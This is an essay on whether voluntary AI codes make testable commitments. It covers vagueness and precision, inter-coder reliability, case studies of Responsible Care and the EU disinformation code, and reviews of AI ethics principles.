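# Voluntary AI Codes: Do They Converge on Testable Commitments or Stay Vague?

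## What makes a promise in an AI code checkable

Voluntary AI codes are published sets of principles, pledges or practices that companies are not legally required to adopt. Since about 2016, governments, companies and international bodies have issued hundreds of them, on matters such as testing AI systems before sale, protecting personal data and labelling AI-generated images. Some are explicitly temporary. For example, the companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 said they intended to follow them until regulation on the same issues took effect.

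Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on those commitments. They note that the voluntary approach lets companies try different ways of reaching a goal and can work across countries with different legal systems. But it carries no penalties and often no monitoring, so a company can sign, change nothing and still look responsible. Whether anyone could detect this depends a good deal on how the commitment is worded. A commitment is a statement in a code that a named party will or will not do something. It is testable if its wording lets an outsider with obtainable evidence determine whether the party kept it.

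### Principles, pledges, codes, standards and laws

Principles, such as the 2019 AI Principles of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy states), name values that should guide conduct. In a pledge, such as the White House commitments, named parties say they will do certain things. A code of conduct, such as the G7 governments' 2023 code for developers of advanced AI, sets out practices for a whole class of organisations. A technical standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on how an organisation manages its AI systems, specifies a product or process closely enough for engineers to build to it or auditors to check against it. A law, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it.

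Drafters use these labels loosely, and a document's title is a poor guide to whether anyone can check its contents.

### Vague, ambiguous and general wording

People call a promise "vague" for several reasons, and only some of them make it hard to check. Roy Sorensen's entry *Vagueness* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from the usual definition, that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. Replacing "noonish" with "within ten minutes of noon" removes them. Common examples of vague terms in AI codes are "appropriate", "robust" and "severe". These words make a promise hard to check only where the code gives no way to settle borderline cases. A code can settle them for "severe" harm, for instance, by defining it as harm above a stated number of deaths or a stated sum of money.

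Ambiguous wording has two or more distinct meanings. "Child" can mean someone's offspring at any age, or a young person. In an AI code, "release" can mean selling access to a model over the internet or publishing the model's files for anyone to run. Drafters can fix ambiguity by stating which meaning they intend. Vagueness is harder to fix. Even when "child" clearly means a young person, the word has no exact age limit, so drafters have to add one, such as "under eighteen".

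General wording can still be precise. "Prime number" applies to infinitely many numbers but has no borderline cases. Similarly, a promise to publish a test report for every model a company sells is general, but anyone can check whether the company has kept it.

Real commitments combine these faults. One of the White House commitments included "protecting children". Wang and colleagues point out that a company might do this by blocking the generation of sexual abuse material or by monitoring how young children use a chatbot, two very different measures. The phrase is general enough to cover both, and it is also vague because the text doesn't set how much of either would be enough.

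### The six elements of a testable commitment

Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show completion. In more detail, a testable commitment has six elements: who acts, what they do, in which cases, to what threshold, by when, and who judges the result on what evidence.

Many published promises lack some of these elements. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. A safety framework is a company's own document stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development, which leaves open whether they would act and in which cases. Thresholds often relied on words like "severe"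 or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. It was often unclear who had the final decision.

An invented pledge shows what filling the gaps involves: "We will test our models thoroughly before release."

The first problem is that "we" can be ambiguous. If a trade association wrote the pledge, "we" could mean the association, every member, or the members collectively, and a company that tested nothing could claim that other members' testing fulfilled the pledge. The wording "Each signatory will test its models thoroughly before release" removes this ambiguity.

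The promise still doesn't specify what kind of testing is required, since an afternoon of typing questions into a chatbot counts as a test. Suppose the drafters pick one danger and write: "Each signatory will put a fixed set of 500 requests for help with computer break-ins to its models before release." The commitment no longer needs the word "thoroughly", because it states how many requests the test must include.

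The phrase "its models" leaves unclear whether the promise covers minor updates and systems that a company uses only internally. The drafters change it to "every model, and every updated version of a model, that it plans to offer to anyone outside the company".

As drafted so far, the promise would still let a company run the test, get a poor result and release the model anyway. So the drafters add a threshold, and the company promises to release the model only if the model gives the requested help in at most 5 of the 500 cases.

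A promise to test "before release" could be met by testing a half-finished version two years earlier. The drafted commitment instead requires a test of the final version between 30 and 14 days before release.

What remains is evidence and a judge, because the company could still keep the results in a drawer. With an outside auditor added, the pledge reads:

> Each signatory will put the same 500 requests for help with computer break-ins to every model and model update that it plans to offer to anyone outside the company. It will test the final version between 14 and 30 days before release, and will release that version only if it gives the requested help in at most 5 of the 500 cases. The auditor named in the annex will read all 500 answers, decide which give help, and publish the count on the day of release.

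The new pledge is easier to check, but it covers only one danger, whereas "thoroughly" at least suggested all of them. A company could also train its model to refuse these 500 requests and not much else. The pledge is still somewhat vague, since an answer that explains how a known attack works but supplies no code is a borderline case of "help". The auditor decides such cases under the pledge's wording, so there is at least a way to settle them.

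Outside reviews of whether companies keep their promises are still rare. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. By then, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commission compliance reviews. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of compliance remain limited, partly because public information is scarce and no standardised external audit exists.

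### Precision and observability

Precision is how narrowly a commitment's wording defines what counts as keeping it. Observability is whether people outside the company can get evidence of compliance. If a hypothetical pledge relied on an auditor for that evidence, removing the auditor would leave the rest of the wording just as precise, but outsiders could no longer tell whether the company had kept the pledge.

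Outsiders may be unable to check even an exact promise. The standard example is the protection of a model's weights, the numbers that make up most of a trained model. A thief who copies them has the model. A company might promise that no more than twenty employees can open the weight files and that every copy needs two signatures, but nobody outside the company would know whether it kept that promise.

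This makes compliance scores harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues gave eleven of the sixteen companies zero on the White House commitment to protect model weights. But they counted only what companies had made public, and they acknowledge that a company with a zero may have had safeguards and not disclosed them, sometimes for good security reasons. A confidential audit would solve part of this problem, because the auditor could see the evidence while the public saw only the verdict.

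A commitment can also be observable but too imprecise to check. If a company promises to support students' education, outsiders can count its scholarships but cannot say how many would fulfill the promise.

Meeting a testable commitment also proves little if the commitment was easy to meet. All sixteen companies met the part of the White House commitments about reporting what their models can do. The researchers convincingly attribute this to market forces, since a company that sells a model has every reason to advertise its abilities. A count of testable commitments should therefore also include how many of them required a company to do something it would not have done anyway.

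### Obligation, precision and delegation

Scholars of international law face similar problems with treaties and declarations. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) replaces the simple division between law and everything else with three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties and subjects their conduct to legal scrutiny. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much power third parties, such as courts or arbitrators, have to interpret and implement the rules, settle disputes over them and, in some cases, make new ones.

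Each dimension is a matter of degree, and each can vary without the others. If one simplifies to "high" and "low", eight combinations are possible, of which these are some:

| Example in Abbott and colleagues | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Early European competition law | High | Low | High |
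| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | High | High | Low |
| Technical standards | Low | High | Low |

A voluntary AI code is by definition low on obligation, and usually low on delegation too. Its drafters can change its precision more easily than either.

Abbott and colleagues grade precision in five steps, from determinate rules that leave only narrow questions of interpretation to wording so loose that no one can determine whether conduct complies. The second-lowest step covers directives like "do not drive recklessly", which take on meaning only in particular situations. Lawyers call these "standards", a confusing term here because a technical standard is nearly the opposite. A community that sets a speed limit decides in advance what is unacceptable, whereas a ban on reckless driving leaves a court to decide afterwards. This can work very well. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust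 law, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and courts have turned the phrase into a detailed body of precedent.

When no court or other third party has much authority to interpret an imprecise rule, the actors it is supposed to govern mostly interpret it themselves. A company that promises "appropriate" safeguards, with no auditor or regulator to interpret the promise, decides what is appropriate. Imprecise wording is often deliberate. Abbott and colleagues regard it as generally a political choice in international agreements. Older industry codes can help show whether such choices ease or delay later law.

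They also warn that a precise rule isn't necessarily a strict one. If drivers normally do 50 miles an hour and understand "slowly" to mean 10 below normal, a sign reading "drive slowly" will slow them more than a speed limit of 55.

*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that in AI governance, too, how binding a text is and how precise it is can vary independently. The study used language models to break policy documents into single rules and tag each rule as testable or not. They tagged as testable 33.3% of the 51 rules in the EU AI Act's articles on high-risk systems, compared with 43.6% of 117 in the voluntary risk framework of the American standards agency NIST and 75.0% of 140 in Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI. The highest share, 85.7% of 77 rules, was in a binding text, the American privacy rule for health records.

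These figures are rough, since the model's tags matched human judgments for only 55% of the AI Act passages compared and 71% to 76% of those in the other documents. "Testable" also had a broader meaning than it has here, because it included rules that only someone with access to a company's internal logs or software could check. Still, the figures don't support the assumption that binding texts are always more exact. Laws may be able to use open wording because regulators and courts can interpret it.

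### How researchers code texts by hand

Any count of the testable commitments in a code depends on how someone reads the text. In hand coding, researchers write categories and instructions for applying them, divide the texts into units such as sentences, and have at least two people label the units independently. They then compare labels, discuss the differences and often revise the instructions. *AI Watermarking* (2026) covers 49 policy documents on marking AI-generated content. Two researchers developed its categories over six rounds on 31 of the documents, then separately coded the other 18.

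The obvious measure of reliability is the share of units on which the coders agree. It flatters them, because two people who labelled at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two coders label 100 sentences from an AI code:

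| | Coder B: testable | Coder B: not testable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: testable | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Coder A: not testable | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100 sentences, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder labels half the sentences "testable". If they chose those labels at random, both would say "testable" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the sentences and both would say "not testable" for 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means the coders achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance agreement.

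On the usual scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". McHugh, in *Interrater Reliability* (2012), a guide for medical researchers, considers this scale too generous and treats anything below 0.60 as inadequate. The example only just meets that threshold.

Kappa also depends on how common a category is. If the coders again agree on 80 of 100 sentences, but both call 5 testable and 75 not testable, and each alone calls another 10 testable, chance agreement rises to 0.745 and kappa falls to about 0.22. Kappa can therefore be low for a code with few testable sentences, even when the coders agree on most sentences. Its model of chance is also open to doubt, since trained coders seldom guess, and McHugh advises reporting both kappa and the percentage agreement.

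Published studies vary in how closely their coders agreed. *AI Watermarking* reports a kappa of 0.86. Datla and colleagues' human coders reached an average of 0.76 on whether a rule was testable, which suggests that trained readers can judge testability fairly consistently. Wang and colleagues report only a percentage, with their two coders initially agreeing on 363 of 480 decisions, or 75.6%. If both coders awarded points at about the final average rate of 53%, kappa would have been roughly 0.51. The whole team then discussed and settled the disputed cases, so the published scores are better founded than that number implies. The team traced many of the disputes to ambiguity in the commitments, so when two careful readers cannot agree on what a promise requires, the problem may lie in the promise.

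Even when coders agree closely, their labels can be wrong, because two coders following the same lax instructions will both be too lenient.

### Agreement on themes and agreement on testable acts

Kappa measures agreement between readers, not between codes. Whether the codes agree depends on whether one compares themes or testable acts. Codes agree on themes when they name the same values or topics, such as transparency or safety, and on testable acts when they require the same checkable actions, with comparable thresholds, dates or evidence.

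Three codes might each have a section on transparency. The first calls for companies to be open about their systems, the second requires a summary of test results within 30 days of release, and the third requires a visible label on generated images. A researcher who counts themes would record full agreement, even though no single act would satisfy all three codes and the first does not specify any act.

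The twelve company frameworks show a milder form of this. They tend to cover the same dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. But Stelling and colleagues gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and the median overall score was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure how fully a document covers good risk management, which is not quite the same as testability. Even so, the gap between 18% and 54% indicates that the firmer commitments were scattered, with one company specific on one point and another company on the next. Counting shared topics would miss this, so a researcher has to compare the actor, the act, the cases, the threshold, the date and the evidence in each commitment.

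## What earlier industry codes did to later law

American chemical manufacturers adopted a voluntary code in 1989, and internet platforms signed a European code on disinformation in 2018. Laws now cover some of the same issues as each code. Supporters of loosely worded codes expect the voluntary wording to become legally binding, which is called hardening. Critics expect displacement, in which a code reduces the demand for law, so binding rules are delayed, weakened or never adopted.

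### Signing first and specifying later

The case for loose wording comes mainly from the study of treaties. Parties with different interests can argue for years over a number, but they may all be willing to sign a text that leaves it out. A party also has good reason to refuse a precise rule if it can't predict how burdensome the rule will be. States, like companies, dislike giving outsiders power over their decisions, and a loose text lets them keep that power.

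According to this argument, the parties try different measures after signing and learn which work. When they return to the text, they have a better idea of a sensible numerical target, and many are already close to meeting it.

The ozone treaties followed roughly this course. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer but did not limit any chemical. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required cuts in named substances by set dates.

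The argument is weakest where it assumes that a loose text will later be made exact. The Vienna Convention was loose, but it was legally binding, and governments that wanted strict limits were among those negotiating the next step. When an industry writes its own code, the companies that would have to make the wording exact are the same ones that would have to obey it. Loose texts can also be used to undermine strict ones. *Hard v. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) argues that binding and non-binding international instruments often work against each other, whereas earlier scholars had treated them almost entirely as alternatives or complements. It is also not settled that parties choose loose texts in order to learn. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) says that scholars have not reached a consensus on soft law, the usual name for non-binding instruments.

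### When it pays to fix the content in advance

Loose wording can also save effort. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) examines when lawmakers should fix a law's content in advance, with a rule such as a speed limit, and when they should leave it to be decided later, with a standard such as a ban on reckless driving.

Whoever writes a rule has to work out the right level of care once. Under a standard, everyone whom the law covers has to work it out for themselves. In a simplified form, a rule is therefore the cheaper choice when

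R < n × s

where R is the cost of working out the content once, s is the cost of working it out in a single case, and n is the number of cases. Suppose it would cost $2 million to design one good test of whether an AI model helps with computer break-ins, and $50,000 for a company to decide for itself what adequate testing means for a new model. The shared test pays for itself after 40 models. If the technology changes so fast that the test is useless after ten, it's better to leave the wording open.

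This favours exact wording for routine matters that come up at every release, and open wording for rare or unfamiliar dangers. Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. The common complaint that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct is partly a complaint about simple rules. A single speed limit forbids harmless fast driving on an empty road and allows driving at the limit in fog, but a more detailed rule could set a lower limit for fog.

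The comparison between exact rules and open standards assumes that everyone knows what compliance costs. If only the company knows, it can exaggerate the cost and do less under an open standard, but not under an exact rule. A voluntary code also usually has no court to interpret it, so if its drafters leave "appropriate" undefined, the word may never be defined.

### How a pledge can head off a law

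*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) formalises the critics' argument by treating political action by consumers like a rival's entry into a market. People who want a law have to organise and lobby for it, which is costly. Companies can deter them by improving voluntarily until the extra benefit of a law no longer justifies the campaign.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would be worth 100 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 30, leaving the public with 70. If companies voluntarily provide benefits worth 71, nobody has a reason to campaign, and the companies avoid providing the other 29 that the law would have required. If organising becomes easier and the campaign costs only 10, the companies have to provide 91 to prevent it.

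Companies can be expected to restrain themselves more as the threat of regulation grows. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies reduced their releases of toxic chemicals where this threat rose, as measured by membership in conservation groups.

Displacement isn't necessarily bad in this model. In the example, the public gets 71 without a law and 70 with one, and the companies save money. The 1998 working paper by Maxwell and colleagues sets out conditions under which self-regulation benefits some people and harms no one. But this depends on the companies actually providing the 71. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, point out that the gains require genuine effort and may still be smaller than those from government regulation. A vague pledge could deter a campaign while providing almost nothing if the public overestimated what the companies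 had promised. Wording matters most to the critics' case here, because an exact pledge is much harder to overestimate.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models how regulators, companies and activists who organise boycotts interact. It finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested the political part of the argument directly through experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups whose demands can produce environmental law. The Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, helped them reach the activists. The experiments tested how presenting companies' voluntary environmental programmes affected support for government regulation across six environmental issues. Fairly modest programmes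 made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

Activists and officials reacted in the same direction as voters, though one might expect them to be harder to satisfy. Still, the experiments measured what people said they wanted, and whether a bill passes also depends on lobbying, elections and chance. The programmes offered small but definite improvements, and someone satisfied by those might not be satisfied by a vague promise to act responsibly. The result on participation also limits the argument, because a code that leaves out important companies should do less to reduce the demand for law.

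### Responsible Care

The best-studied industry code is Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, created in October 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another, so even a careful company suffered from the others' reputation. Nash observes in a chapter for the US National Academies that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and governments see as untrustworthy, out of control or inherently unsafe.

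*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which every member of the industry's trade association had to adopt. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes covering matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport. Together, the codes contained more than 100 management practices. They specified the functions companies had to perform and the specialists they had to employ, but not the results they had to achieve. On pollution, they required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

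Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so, partly because antitrust law restricts how far competitors can punish one another.

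These features leave two openings for companies that don't intend to change. Economists call it adverse selection when poor performers join to hide among the good ones, and moral hazard when members adopt the code on paper but skip the work. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the damage from failure often falls on the whole industry, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others.

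But a code without penalties might still work. Executives don't like to look bad in front of their peers, and the association held thousands of meetings a year at which leading companies could press the laggards. Members could also pick up useful techniques from each other, or come to see pollution differently.

King and Lenox tested these possibilities using the Toxic Release Inventory, a public database to which American factories above a certain size have had to report their emissions since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because the members were large, they owned about a third of the facilities.

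To compare very different factories, the researchers first weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers emergency action under federal law. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated, for each branch of the industry and each year, how much a facility of a given size would normally emit. A facility's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions, and a company's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by size.

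The members were bigger, better known and more focused on chemicals than non-members. They also worked in dirtier sectors and polluted more than other companies in the same sector. This is consistent with adverse selection, but also with the more innocent explanation that companies with the most to fix had the most to gain from joining.

After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members on the relative score. The difference was 0.045 points a year at company level, about a ninth of a standard deviation, and was statistically significant. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the estimate remained negative but was no longer significant. That estimate relies only on the companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. They therefore advise caution about saying that membership slowed improvement, but are more confident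 that it did not speed improvement up.

A before-and-after comparison of total emissions gives a similar result. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members, and the gap remained significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew public attention to companies outside it.

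Members may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully at the start. The models also account for only a small part of the variation between companies, and the codes covered more than emissions. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox attributed the industry's long-run improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

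King and Lenox contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that sets safety standards for American nuclear plants. Earlier research had judged the institute highly successful. It had fewer members than the programme, and regulation limited competition between them. It could also turn to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that industry codes may need penalties from "informed outsiders", such as regulators, independent certifiers or the press.

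By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the industry's reply in the Duke Chronicle. The industry's association also came to require outside auditors to certify members' management systems. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King's account for the Tuck School of Business, cites a federal report that credits the research with directly helping to improve the programme.

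Certification made it harder to adopt the code only on paper. It did less to address the code's lack of targets, because auditors who certify a management system mainly check whether a company has goals and procedures, not whether the goals are demanding. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they cannot show whether outside checks reduced pollution.

Responsible Care's effect on law is harder to judge than its effect on its members. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, note that the programme had much in common with section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1990. That section requires companies to list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophic accident could happen, and write and carry out a plan to prevent one. The association drew up its programme at around the same time as Congress was debating the amendments, so the similarity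 could mean that the code prepared the way for the law, that the industry anticipated the law, or that the two were similar responses to Bhopal. Supporters of voluntary codes can fairly say that Responsible Care did not prevent legislation, but not that it caused the law.

### The European disinformation code

The steps from loose text to legal recognition are easier to follow in the European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and advertising associations signed the first version in October 2018, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later. It covered political advertising, fake accounts, tools for users, access for researchers, and the advertising income of sites that spread disinformation.

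In much of the code, signatories promised only to make an effort. For example, they promised reasonable efforts towards devising ways to disclose advertisements about political issues, a promise a company could have kept without disclosing any. Before the code took effect, an advisory group of media organisations, fact-checkers, academics and civil society groups objected that it had no measurable objectives and no means of monitoring or enforcement.

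The European Commission reached a similar view two years later. Its September 2020 assessment found that platforms applied the code unevenly across services and countries, that signatories lacked shared definitions, and that there were no agreed indicators for judging whether the measures worked. In May 2021 the Commission published guidance on what a stronger code should contain.

The 34 signatories published the new version in June 2022. It had 44 commitments and 128 more specific measures, many of them tied to figures that companies must report, such as how many political and issue advertisements a platform accepted and labelled. The largest platforms report every six months. These changes made the code much easier to check, but the figures mostly measure activity, such as how many accounts a platform removed, rather than how much disinformation remained.

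Signing remained optional, and so did most of the contents, since each company chose which commitments to accept. Twitter left altogether in May 2023.

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation gained legal weight through the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. In February 2025 the European Commission and the board of national regulators recognised the code as a code of conduct under the Act, with effect from 1 July 2025. Companies still don't have to sign. If they do, the Act's annual independent audits also cover their commitments under the code, and regulators can use the code as a benchmark for judging whether they have dealt with disinformation adequately.

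Some companies reacted by promising less. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube, and that it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments before the change took effect. Companies may abandon commitments they accepted when breaking them had no consequences once those commitments move into law, so the wording of a voluntary code can overstate how much agreement lawmakers have to build on.

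Supporters of signing first can reasonably cite this case. The 2018 code was weak, but it led companies to publish reports, which helped the Commission identify what was missing, and the next version supplied much of it. Critics can answer that the code became precise only because legislation was coming. The Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and negotiators agreed on it in April 2022, two months before the new code appeared. It is also hard to show that the first code delayed legislation, as critics claim. The Commission proposed the Act only about two years after that code, and nobody can say whether it would have done so sooner without one.

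### What each side predicts for AI

If loose wording is a step towards law, we would expect later versions of AI codes to add thresholds, dates and required evidence in response to what companies learned from earlier versions. We would then expect lawmakers to borrow the tested wording, and signatories to resist such laws less than other companies do, because they already comply with much of what the laws require.

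If voluntary codes displace law, we would expect companies to offer them when legislation looks likely and lose interest when the threat recedes. Politicians would cite the codes as a reason to wait. Codes that nearly every leading company has signed would weaken support for regulation the most, as in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. Any law that passed would require little beyond what the companies had already promised.

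A law that copies a code's wording fits both accounts, so copying alone does little to show which is right. Whether the law made companies do anything new is more useful evidence, as is whether the code became more exact before lawmakers threatened to act or only afterwards.

Evidence of what companies did will be harder to get for AI than it was for chemicals. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because a federal law already required both to report their emissions every year in the same units. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

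## 2016 to 2022: principles multiply and researchers count their themes

Most of the early AI codes came out within about three years. Early in 2018, Jessica Fjeld, a researcher at Harvard, felt she was hearing about a new set of principles "every other day". She noticed "some recurring vocabulary" but couldn't tell how similar the documents were (Berkman Klein Center, *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, 2020).

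Several teams then collected and compared them. One of the first efforts, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018), covered 27 sets. *Worldwide AI ethics*, by Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), covered 200 documents, of which 61 appeared in 2018 and 129 between 2017 and 2019. They suggest that a run of scandals helped cause the boom. In 2016 journalists reported that COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and the public learned that Cambridge Analytica had used people's data without consent to target political advertising. The timing fits this explanation, but Corrêa and colleagues did not test it.

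Companies and governments each wrote about a quarter of the 200 documents. The United States produced 58, Britain 24 and all of Africa one. This imbalance arose partly because the team could read only English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish.

### How the reviews chose and labelled documents

The review with the best-documented search is Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), which found 84 eligible documents. Four web pages that list AI principles yielded 27, and Google searches for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", added 28. Following up references in those documents added 17, and watching for new publications until April 2019 added the last 12. To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, refer to AI or a related idea in its title or description, and take a moral position on what people should do.

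One researcher then tagged every relevant passage, using 3,457 labels, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. Two researchers sorted those 1,180 into eleven principles. The article gives no kappa or percentage agreement, so readers can't tell how often the two disagreed.

No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Solidarity was the least common, appearing in only six.

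Most of the documents did not commit their issuers to anything. The sample included a report by a House of Lords committee and a research paper on how criminals might misuse AI. Only 24 of the 84 documents addressed people within the issuer's own sphere, such as its members or employees, and 13 did not specify an audience. The number of organisations that promised to be transparent must therefore be well below 73.

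Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, used a smaller and more selective sample. He searched six databases and search engines for documents up to five years old and chose 21 guidelines that covered AI ethics broadly and mattered internationally. He left out national documents, except those from the European Union, the United States and China, and company policies, except well-known ones such as Google's and Microsoft's. An issue counted only if a guideline discussed it explicitly in at least one paragraph, unless the document was so short that it only mentioned issues briefly. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21. The published version of 2020 covers 22 guidelines and has similar results. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) gives them as 82% for privacy and for fairness, 77% for accountability and 73% for transparency.

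In *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) identified 47 principles in 36 documents from several types of institution. They grouped the principles into eight themes, which they called a "normative core".

The three reviews agree on which themes are common, but their percentages differ considerably. In the table, the figures for Hagendorff come from the first version of the paper, and those for Fjeld and colleagues are as reported by Corrêa and colleagues.

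| Review | Documents | Transparency | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 87% | 81% | 56% |
| Hagendorff | 21 | 71% | 81% | 81% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 94% | 100% | 97% |

The share of documents that include privacy ranges from just over half to nearly all, depending on the review. Differences in the samples probably explain much of this, because Jobin and colleagues accepted documents on narrower subjects, such as robotics research or the future of work. The reviews also labelled themes differently. Hagendorff counted explainability, meaning whether people can understand why a system produced a result, separately from transparency. The other two reviews combined them, which raises their counts for transparency.

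Hagendorff's table also shows that a theme count is a poor guide to what a document contains. Microsoft's principles ran to 75 words, Google's to 882 and an IBM guide for designers to 4,488, yet Hagendorff credited each with six issues. He did not credit Google with accountability, even though one of its principles has the heading "Be accountable to people". The text under that heading offers "appropriate opportunities for feedback" and human control of the technology, and Hagendorff did credit Google with human oversight. Another careful reader could have credited it with accountability too.

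### How many documents offered practical means

Corrêa and colleagues assembled 200 documents, the largest sample among the reviews that coded principles in detail. They merged two public collections, one of 167 documents and one of 90, removed the duplicates and searched the web for more. Team members each read and coded a share of the documents. One person then went through all 200 again, and the team discussed doubtful cases. Having one person review everything makes the coding more uniform, but any habitual mistake by that reviewer would affect the whole dataset. Unlike the earlier teams, they published their data, so other researchers can check their work.

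They ended up with 17 groups of principles, and the most common ones were much the same as in the earlier reviews. They also recorded what sort of document each one was. Almost all, 96%, stated norms or recommendations. Only 2%, or four documents, offered practical means of following them, such as a self-assessment survey or a method for reducing bias in a model. And 98% proposed guidelines without legal force, while 4.5% proposed binding rules. (Some did both.)

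The 2% figure counts documents that supply practical tools, which isn't the same as making testable commitments. A company could promise to publish its test results by a fixed date, and its document would not count as practical unless it also supplied a tool. A long self-assessment survey could count even if nobody had to fill it in. Still, other reviews also found little practical guidance. Hagendorff found technical explanations in only two of the 21 guidelines he reviewed, and those in one of the two were very sparse. Franzke studied 70 guidelines in 2022 and concluded that they largely ignore how to apply principles to the use of technology, according to *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025).

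The broadest search covered far more than statements of principle. In *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Gutierrez and Marchant describe a database of AI soft law they built at Arizona State University. They looked for every use of soft law to govern AI, whatever the issue, institution or jurisdiction, as Gutierrez explains in Carnegie Council's *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021). A programme qualified if it set "substantive expectations" that governments could not directly enforce. They found 634 such programmes from 2001 to 2019, and Tech Monitor reports that around 90% dated from 2017 or later.

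This definition is wide enough to include programmes that no government enforces but that have an auditor or a complaints procedure. *Transitioning From Ideas to Action* (Gutierrez, 2021) identifies reliance on aligned incentives as soft law's most cited weakness. An organisation has no reason to create a means of enforcement until it decides that enforcement serves its own interests.

### What documents mean by "transparency"

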